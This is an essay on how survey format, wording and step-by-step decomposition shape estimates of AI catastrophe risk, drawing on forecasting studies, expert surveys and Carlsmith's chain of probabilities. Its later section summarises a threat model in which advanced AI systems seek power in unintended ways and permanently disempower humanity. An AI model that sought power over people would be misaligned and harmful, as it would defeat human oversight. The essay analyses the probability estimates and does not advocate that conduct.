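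The researchers also varied the odds of success. Numbers did not raise support for the missions with good prospects, as they would have if they had made people react more strongly to the odds. Support dropped most in the versions with middling prospects. The numbers didn't seem to confuse people either. People felt slightly more confident in their decisions with numbers than with words, although that difference could also be due to chance.

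Some of the caution may have been because the numbers described worse odds than the words did. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into seven equal bands and used the middle of each, so "unlikely", which described the risk of killing or wounding civilians, became 35%. Yet according to a review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use elsewhere in their paper, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Someone who understood the phrases that way would have given the raid a 0.69 × 0.85 = 59% chance of success and a 16% chance of harming civilians. The numeric version implied a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of success and stated a 35% chance of harming civilians.

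The officials may have read "unlikely" as closer to 30%, as the Canadian and British analysts did, which would make the difference smaller. But the worse odds could also have hidden some of the effect of false rigour that critics fear. If the higher risk to civilians lowered support by one point and the appearance of precision raised it by a quarter of a point, the experiment would have shown only a drop of three-quarters of a point. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of false rigour but only weak evidence against a small one.

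Everyone given the hostage scenario was also told that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. People who hear "10%" in a podcast clip seldom get that warning. The scenario's numbers ran from 35% to 95%, whereas most estimates of AI catastrophe are lower, and people may react differently to a small chance of an enormous loss. It is also less obvious what caution would mean for AI. An official who doubts the raid can ask for more surveillance, but people disagree about whether the gamble in AI is to keep building more powerful systems or to stop. Both sides could at least welcome the greater willingness to look for more information.

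### Answering in numbers

In a second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants judged the chances that statements about foreign affairs were true. Thirty concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer in percentages or with one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

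To score the phrases, the researchers had to convert them into numbers. For each question, they averaged the percentages that fell in each phrase's band. They used that average as the answer of everyone who had chosen the phrase and everyone whose percentage fell in the band, so that neither group could gain or lose from finer distinctions. On this measure, officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who answered in words. The researchers then tried other ways of converting the phrases.

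| Meaning assigned to each phrase | Extra error with numbers, officials | Extra error with numbers, online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage in the same band on the same question | 14% | 11% |
| Midpoint of seven equal bands | 11% | 10% |
| Official US intelligence ranges | 8% | 5% |
| Usual meanings, from Mosteller and Youtz | 6% | 4% |

Numeric answers did worse than answers in words under every assumption, but more than half of the difference depends on what participants meant by their words. The researchers couldn't determine this because participants may not have followed the scale on the screen.

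The extra error came from overconfidence. Officials' answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 when they used words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that someone who is nearly sure but has a small doubt may start at 100% and come down to 95%. With phrases, the same person may step down from "almost certain" to "very likely", which the scale counts as about 80%. If such people are right seven times in ten, their expected Brier score is 0.27 at 95% and 0.22 at 80%, so using the phrase improves their score even though they know nothing more.

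When the researchers accounted for how extreme people's answers were, and for the extra damage extreme answers did in the numeric group, the difference between the formats disappeared. Being good with numbers didn't protect people from this effect. That counts against the simplest version of the second-language theory, that people uncomfortable with mathematics garble their beliefs when translating them into numbers. The results support the narrower claim that a percentage scale gives people more room to be overconfident.

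Using numbers seemed to hurt the weakest judges most. Without the worst-scoring quarter of participants, the penalty for using numbers fell to 5% among officials and 3% online, and people who scored better than the median showed no statistically significant penalty. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser therefore think that training or more effort would remove much of the problem. They may be right, but some of this pattern could be an artefact. If they used the same cut-off for both formats, dropping the worst scorers would have removed more people from the numeric group, which would shrink the difference even if using numbers had worsened everyone's scores equally.

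### The larger study of officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgements from similar surveys of a larger group, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, over nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023. Most questions again concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Those answers had an average Brier score of about 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

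Over the whole survey, 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled it out. Friedman calculates that 96% of officials would have scored better by making every answer less certain. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly officials judge in their own work. Surveys can make people look overconfident by including too many questions whose answers are exceptions to what people have learned from experience. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a paper on number sense and probability judgements, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment. The officials also answered the survey with little time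 and nothing at stake. By contrast, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* cites work by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found that analysts' real strategic forecasts were underconfident and that making them more extreme would remove much of the bias.

Results from factual questions may also not carry over to forecasts about AI, because nobody can look up what AI will do by 2050 the way they could look up NATO's spending. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about things that are knowable in principle from uncertainty due to chance, and an AI catastrophe would involve both. Friedman's surveys included 2,546 forecasts, and officials were even more overconfident on those than on factual questions, though the forecasts may have been harder.

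### Do the two studies conflict?

In four waves of the survey, Friedman asked randomly chosen officials to answer in phrases instead of numbers, which produced 13,480 more judgements. Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers had no meaningful effect on the results, since officials were overconfident in both formats. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2017 experiment, which tested which format produced more error. The 2025 study tested whether the same kind of bias appeared in both formats, and a bias can appear in both but be worse in one.

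Friedman's own figures suggest that this happened, most clearly at the low end of the scale. Statements that officials called "remote" were true 12% of the time. On the survey's scale "remote" meant 0% to 14%, so these officials were about right. Statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because the percentages come from every session while the phrases come from only four waves, and officials may have saved "remote" for statements they found absurd. The difference still deserves more attention than Friedman gives it, since most estimates of AI catastrophe are at the low end.

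The larger study also almost certainly includes the August 2015 National War College class used in the 2017 experiment, so the two are not fully independent tests. Neither can show whether asking for a number changes what people believe or only how they report it. A better test would have people give their answers as either numbers or phrases and then bet on them. The bets would show how sure people were without converting the phrases to numbers.

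### What brief training changes

Friedman also tested whether a briefing could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading a briefing that showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less certain answers. Another 643 went straight to the questions. Those who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This 6% improvement came almost entirely from less extreme answers, and the average official still scored worse than someone who always answered 50% would have.

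General advice to be less confident helps only people who are too confident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course that included repeated tests and feedback. On true-or-false questions, such as whether New York had a larger population than Tokyo, the analysts started out underconfident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, they gave ranges that were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. After the course, their ranges were better, but the analysts were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. The study had no comparison group, but the analysts seem to have learned to doubt themselves in general, without getting better at recognizing what they knew.

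*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result. Residents who received feedback were about as overconfident in their wrong diagnoses as those who did not, and less confident in their correct ones.

Shifting every answer towards 50% can badly distort estimates of rare events. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. Applied to extinction from AI, that advice would move both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to near 40%. The correction suits a survey in which many of the unlikely-sounding statements are true, and nobody knows whether predictions about AI are like that. Friedman's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about AI risk in either direction, but they don't establish how far that person's estimate should move.

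### A year of forecasting

The Good Judgment Project ran a more ambitious test of training over its four annual tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a training module of under an hour or to no training. In the main version, forecasters learned to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for biases such as overconfidence.

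The training improved average Brier scores by 10% in the first year, then by 12%, 6% and 7%. An alternative first-year module taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and it produced an 11% gain. These effects are impressive for less than an hour's work, especially since forecasters were still making predictions months later. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) still found the gains from the first two years after accounting for when people made forecasts and how often they revised them.

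In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each forecast. Those who said they had used a reference class were the most accurate. This may be partly because forecasters can use a reference class only where similar cases exist, and those questions may be easier. Those who ticked "post-mortem analysis" scored worst, probably because people conduct post-mortems after they have been wrong.

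People who came back for another year had more practice but were no more accurate than newcomers, once the researchers took training into account. People who revised their forecasts on the same question more often tended to be more accurate. But they chose how often to revise, so the most motivated forecasters may have done it most, and each revision also let them use newer information.

Forecasts improved much more as the event approached than they did with training. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the first year, people who worked alone without training averaged 0.44 in the first week of a question and 0.31 in the last, and the average question stayed open for 102 days. Training in probability improved the first-week score to 0.40, a gain about a third as large.

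Working in teams also helped, and some people were better forecasters than others. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 forecasters over the first two years, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and finds that the same people tended to remain accurate. The accuracy of a forecast in the tournament therefore depended partly on the forecaster, the training, the team and the date, as well as on any effect of using a number.

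In the Good Judgment Project, even the forecasters without training gave numbers and could see their own scores and ranks. The gain of 6% to 12% is what training added for people who already had those things. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether putting numbers on beliefs makes people reason better, or how much seeing scores helps. The 2017 experiment did vary the format, but its participants had no training and hadn't yet seen any scores. Neither study compares words with numbers among people who train for an hour and then see their scores for a year.

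Numbers can still be valuable because they make feedback possible. Nobody can tell a forecaster that events called "likely" happened too seldom without first agreeing what "likely" means. Kelly and Mandel point to weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all get timely feedback and have excellent calibration. The 2017 experiment suggests that a number may do a little harm on the day someone writes it down, but its benefit may come months later, when the outcome shows how wrong it was.

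### Estimating catastrophe without feedback

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has the number but few of these other advantages. Training is the easiest to get. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post by a grant-making organisation, explains that the organisation's staff often put probabilities on long-range questions about AI, and discusses calibration training as one practical way to improve. Such training uses questions with known answers and can teach people how often they are wrong when they feel 90% sure. But an AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class, and using reference classes was the principle most closely associated with accuracy in the tournament.

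People can't get useful feedback on their forecasts of the catastrophe itself. They can get it on nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June, but most people who state a p(doom) in public have no published record of such forecasts. They also have little to gain from accuracy, because an interviewer or an audience may reward a striking or reassuring figure. Forecasters in the tournament did best in the last week before a question closed, while an estimate for 2100 concerns an event that may be more than seventy years away.

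Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were in a better position than most public figures, because they had months to debate their estimates and some of their questions soon had outcomes. A number given on the spot in an interview is more like an answer in Friedman's surveys, which measured quick intuition. Both appear as a single percentage, so a listener can't tell how much thought went into either.

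It isn't clear whether the resulting errors would overstate or understate the risk. If asking for a number makes people too certain, it pushes any estimate below 50% closer to zero. Someone who would have called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" might write 0.1%, understating the risk as they see it. Critics usually suspect the opposite, that numbers inflate the danger.

Another bias in Friedman's data pushes estimates up. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, when the total should have been 100% at most. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, and the usual question about p(doom) mentions only the catastrophe. A survey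 of AI experts could test for this bias by asking half of them for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the other half for the chance of reaching 2100 without one.

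## How the form of the question moves the estimate

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, recalled wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists, in the 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

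The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in a different format. They read ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen from 2% by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, that lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

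### Two changes at once

The graduates answered in a new format, "1 in X" instead of a percentage, after reading a list of rare events. No group got only one of these changes, so the result can't show which mattered more. Being asked again may also have suggested to people that their first answers were wrong. Randomly assigning people to four groups, one for each combination of format and list or no list, would separate the effects of the two changes.

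Asking for a percentage may make estimates of very small risks too high. People tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. To give 1 in 30 million as a percentage, they would have to write 0.0000033%. Someone who thinks extinction conceivable but extremely unlikely may find 0% too dismissive and settle for 1% or 2%. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a Rethink Priorities survey, reports that US adults' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was about 15%. In the "1 in X" format, a respondent can make the risk ten times smaller by adding a zero, so that format may produce answers that are too low.

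The examples could have affected answers through anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. The institute found some evidence of this. When it reran the survey without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated about rare events, or might be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk was very low. If the second explanation is right, people who answered "2%" and people who answered "1 in 30 million" both meant only "very unlikely".

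The two sets of answers roughly agree on AI's share of the total extinction risk, which was 40% when people used percentages and 50% when they used "1 in X". Dividing one median by another is a rough way to calculate these shares, but they suggest that the graduates had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of how large any of those dangers is.

### Whether experts would move as far

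Experts' and superforecasters' estimates may depend less on how the question is asked. Many of the experts had formed a view on AI before the tournament, and superforecasters have long practice with probabilities. Superforecasters are also willing to give very small numbers. In Hadshar's post, their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public on the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve. But those questions were near-term, and accuracy on them doesn't prove that someone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

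The wording of a question can also change experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey of AI researchers that used two versions of each prediction question. One asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A researcher who thinks an event has an even chance of happening within 25 years should answer "25 years" to the first version and "50%" to the second. Yet the wording affected the answers to every prediction question, and the organisers averaged the two versions. Because the questions were about when AI would reach certain abilities, the results don't show how far a "1 in X" format would move experts' estimates of extinction.

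When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger, the institute had not yet asked experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" question. If the experts' estimate fell by a factor of only 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, it would go from 3% to 1 in 20,000. By comparison, four months of debate lowered the AI experts' median from 6% to 3%.

### Better ways to ask about small risks

People usually treat a very small chance as if it were zero, but once asked to think about it, they tend to treat it as much larger than it is. A survey question about extinction may therefore inflate the answer. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) sets out the institute's plans for studying this problem. One idea was to name an event of known probability, such as a lightning strike, and ask whether the risk of extinction is higher or lower.

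Karger tried this during the interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so the error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4.

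One guess proves little, but this one shows how an example can inform an estimate as well as anchor it. The example raised Rodriguez's estimate, whereas the list lowered the graduates' estimates. The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. Hardly anyone has similar knowledge of how AI compares with lightning, so when the question is about extinction, the examples mostly remind people what small probabilities look like.

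Readers of Morris's post suggested other methods. Stan Pinsent proposed asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower answer. Pinsent also wanted to show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% risk of extinction from biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would see that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and could then revise either number. The tournament's threshold was fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require 99.99994% of humanity to die. Vasco Grilo suspected that many participants were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% or 99.99%, and suggested asking about those losses separately.

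These methods can expose contradictions before the outcome is known, but they can't show that an estimate is right, because perfectly consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, like the one about stings, or simulated worlds in which they control the probabilities. Karger described an experiment of this kind led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred people had taken part, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate low probabilities than others, but Karger warned that the result might not hold up. Even a method that works for stings might fail for AI, since people die of stings every year and AI has never caused human extinction.

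### Three versions for AI researchers

The largest body of expert estimates comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers several times. In 2023, it randomly gave each of 2,778 researchers one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, and also 5% among those asked the same question with a limit of 100 years. It was 10% among those asked how likely this was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI.

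AI Impacts' *FAQ* reasonably concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk however the question is worded, but the answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit didn't change the median. Researchers might have ignored it, which would suggest that their number expressed a general level of worry. Or they might have thought that any such disaster would come within a century, in which case the answers should be the same.

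People answered all three versions with ordinary probabilities, so these results can't rule out an effect like the one among the graduates. AI Impacts separately argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as tiny risks. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not.

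The last two points are good evidence that most researchers didn't mean anything like 1 in 30 million. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because it assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. They may instead pick a number that sounds small to them. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about extinction from AI before putting the chance at about 15%.

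### Who chose to answer

Critics have also questioned whether the researchers who answered are typical. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* disputes Max Tegmark's claim in *Time* that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from the 2022 survey, for which AI Impacts invited 4,271 people. Of the 738 who responded, only 162 answered the question about losing control, which the critic counted as a response rate of 4%.

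That calculation is misleading. AI Impacts showed each version to a random subset of respondents, so the 162 were a fair sample of the 738, and the relevant response rate was 17%. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Tegmark's version of the result had a different fault, because the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the probability was for extinction alone.

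Nonresponse is a more serious problem, since about 85% of those invited in 2023 did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI. If people who share that focus were keener to respond, they could have raised the median. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents. It also found the same 5% median among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

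This makes it very unlikely that committed activists produced the result. It doesn't establish what the other 85% would have said, because someone who has never thought about extinction might still take a survey on the future of AI because they expect dramatic progress. The known differences in who responded don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. For instance, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates when they did. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, was still promising the results soon.

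### A lecture audience at Harvard

Selection had a much larger effect in a survey at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median estimate of 70% after the event, for the same outcome that AI researchers had put at 5%.

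Most of that gap existed before Soares had spoken. The audience's median was already 50%, and the event raised the average answer only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People chose from seven bands, so the median jumped 20 points when it moved from the 40–60% band to the next. Social pressure may account for some of the change, since people had just heard a speaker argue that the danger was great. Those who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a trend.

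Kestin and Soares had also changed the question. They took one version from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% if nobody restrains the companies and 10% if governments step in, and thinks the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%, but they should answer 70% to Kestin and Soares's question.

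The bands may also have pushed answers up. Five of the seven covered probabilities above 20%, which could have made a high answer look normal. A single band covered everything below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was 3% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 in 30 million.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Their data can't separate the effect of the added assumption from the effect of who came, but another of their questions shows that the audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of US voters in 2023. Opinions may have shifted by 2026, but the question's wording can't explain the difference, because it was identical each time and included no assumption about companies. Kestin and Soares could have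 measured the effect of the assumption by leaving it out for a random half of the audience.

### What has to accompany an estimate

The surveys in this table could all supply a headline about the chance that AI destroys humanity.

| Who answered | Event | Form of answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Percentage | 2% |
| The same sample, asked again | Extinction from AI by 2100 | "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 30 million |
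| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | Any probability | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | Any probability | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | Seven bands | 40–60% |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | The same | Seven bands | 60–80% |

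The two rows for each group can fairly be compared. The graduates' answers show the combined effect of a new format and a list of examples, the researchers' answers show the effect of naming loss of control as the cause, and the Harvard answers show what changed during one evening. The Harvard audience and the AI researchers were different people answering on different dates, with different assumptions and answer formats, so comparing their answers can't show how much each difference contributed.

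A published estimate therefore needs to come with the exact question, including the period, any assumption about what companies and governments do, and whether outcomes short of extinction count. Readers also need to know how respondents could answer, what examples or arguments they had just seen, how the organisers found them and how many of those invited replied. The odds of 10% and 20% that alarmed millions of people in September 2026, according to Axios, came with little of this information. With little extra effort, survey organisers could also ask a random half of their respondents for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X". If the two medians were close, readers would have some reason to trust the size of the number. If they differed by a factor of thousands, the organisers should publish both.

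## Building an estimate from parts and finding where people disagree

A single probability of AI catastrophe has to cover the pace of research, the behaviour of future systems, the choices of companies and governments, and people's ability to recover from mistakes. Forecasters often try to make this judgement easier by splitting it into steps and giving each step its own probability. Two people who split the question the same way can also see which steps they disagree about.

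The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second, which is its chance given that the first happens. Suppose a traveller's flight has an 80% chance of landing on time, and the last bus into town runs on 90% of the nights when the flight is on time. The chance that the flight lands on time and the bus runs is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Snow delays flights and stops buses, so over all nights the bus runs only 75% of the time. Multiplying by 75% instead would give 60%, which is too low because an on-time flight is evidence of good weather.

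### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

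| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
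| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the steps. He gives the third step only 40% partly because a system only needs to behave well in the situations it will meet, and testing should reveal many problems before anyone uses it. He also gives the fifth step 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of all humanity.

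The total is the product of the steps, so changing one step changes the total in proportion. Raising the third step from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%, while making the last step certain raises it only to 5.4%. A critic should therefore spend more time on the third or fifth step than on the sixth. Raising each of the first five steps by 10 percentage points would bring the total to 12%, and lowering each by 10 points would bring it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

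In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but he didn't say in the note announcing this which steps had changed. The total could have doubled because the third step alone doubled, or because each of the first five rose by about 15% of its value, such as from 40% to 46%. Readers therefore can't tell from the revision what changed his mind, although they could use the original calculation to find exactly where they disagreed with him.

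### Do long chains make the danger look too small?

Carlsmith discusses three ways a chain of steps like his can produce too low an estimate. First, people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 80% can get at most 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve, even if the longer list only describes the same events in more detail. Second, when people estimate a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have happened, which is the same mistake as multiplying by 75% in the bus example. Third, the catastrophe can happen even if a step is false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

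The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to survive six stages and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown unusual strength, which should raise his odds at the later ones. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, his overall chance would have been 14%.

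Silver later acknowledged that the 2% estimate was far too low, though Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that. As titotal points out, the stages were still real obstacles, and someone who ignored them would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain.

Mistakes in a chain also multiply. If each of six probabilities were 1.5 times too high, the final estimate would be about 11 times too high. Independent mistakes would partly cancel, but the final estimate would still typically be wrong by a factor of two or three.

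Carlsmith replies that a short estimate can leave the same steps unstated. Someone who says "30%" has taken a position on all six, probably without noticing. Their estimate requires probabilities averaging about 82% per step in Carlsmith's chain, unless they also think another route to catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith adds that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. His reply is a good reason to write the steps down, but it gives weaker support for trusting the probability obtained by multiplying them.

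As a check, Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This total should be at least as high as the 5.1% from his six steps, because every scenario that satisfies the six also satisfies the three, and the shorter version includes cases without strong incentives. The inconsistency is too small to matter at this level of precision. The rough agreement doesn't rule out bias, because Carlsmith was already used to the six steps and tried to make the versions match.

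A more serious problem is deciding which outcome depends on many conditions. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to be true, and if any one is false, catastrophe doesn't happen by that route. Some people who are very worried about AI argue that survival is the outcome with many conditions. Suppose powerful AI will kill everyone unless technical safety work, regulation and international cooperation all succeed, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The probability of survival is then only about 51%. Someone who accepts this could think people are quite likely to succeed at each task and still be far more worried than Carlsmith.

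Nobody can score Carlsmith's overall estimate before 2070, so these arguments can't show whether splitting the question made his answer more accurate. Researchers can test the method on questions with known answers by randomly assigning people to estimate an event's probability directly or step by step.

### Averaging over uncertain models

People may also be unsure what probability to assign to a step, or which model of the future is right. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to two models, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and one with a 10% risk. The arithmetic mean of the two risks is 5.05%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%.

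For someone deciding how to bet, 5.05% is correct. If 2,000 possible worlds were split evenly between the two models, about one of the 1,000 low-risk worlds and about 100 of the 1,000 high-risk worlds would end in catastrophe, for a total of about 101 in 2,000.

This choice made a large difference in an essay entered for a 2022 prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had invited people to change its estimates of AI risk. The essay surveyed members of an online community about steps much like Carlsmith's and combined their answers into many possible chains. Its headline risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%, close to the fund's existing estimate. About a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, while 7.6% had a risk above 35%, and these few high-risk worlds greatly raised the arithmetic mean.

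One critic objected with an example in which a fair coin decides whether a second coin will land heads 99% or 1% of the time. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The same method also gives 9.9% for tails, although the two chances should add up to 100%. The author replied that the essay's calculation had used odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for the coin.

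Using odds doesn't solve the problem for less symmetrical cases. Suppose an event has a probability of either 1% or 49%, with equal weight on each, and someone offers a bet that pays $80 if it happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet has an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which implies an expected loss of $11. A person who took many such bets would gain about $5 per bet on average, so rejecting them because of the geometric mean would be a mistake.

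The geometric mean also depends on how someone describes the same uncertainty. A 10% risk could be an even split between 9.9% and 10.1%, an even split between 1% and 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 10% each time, but the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 10%, 4.6% and 0.3% respectively.

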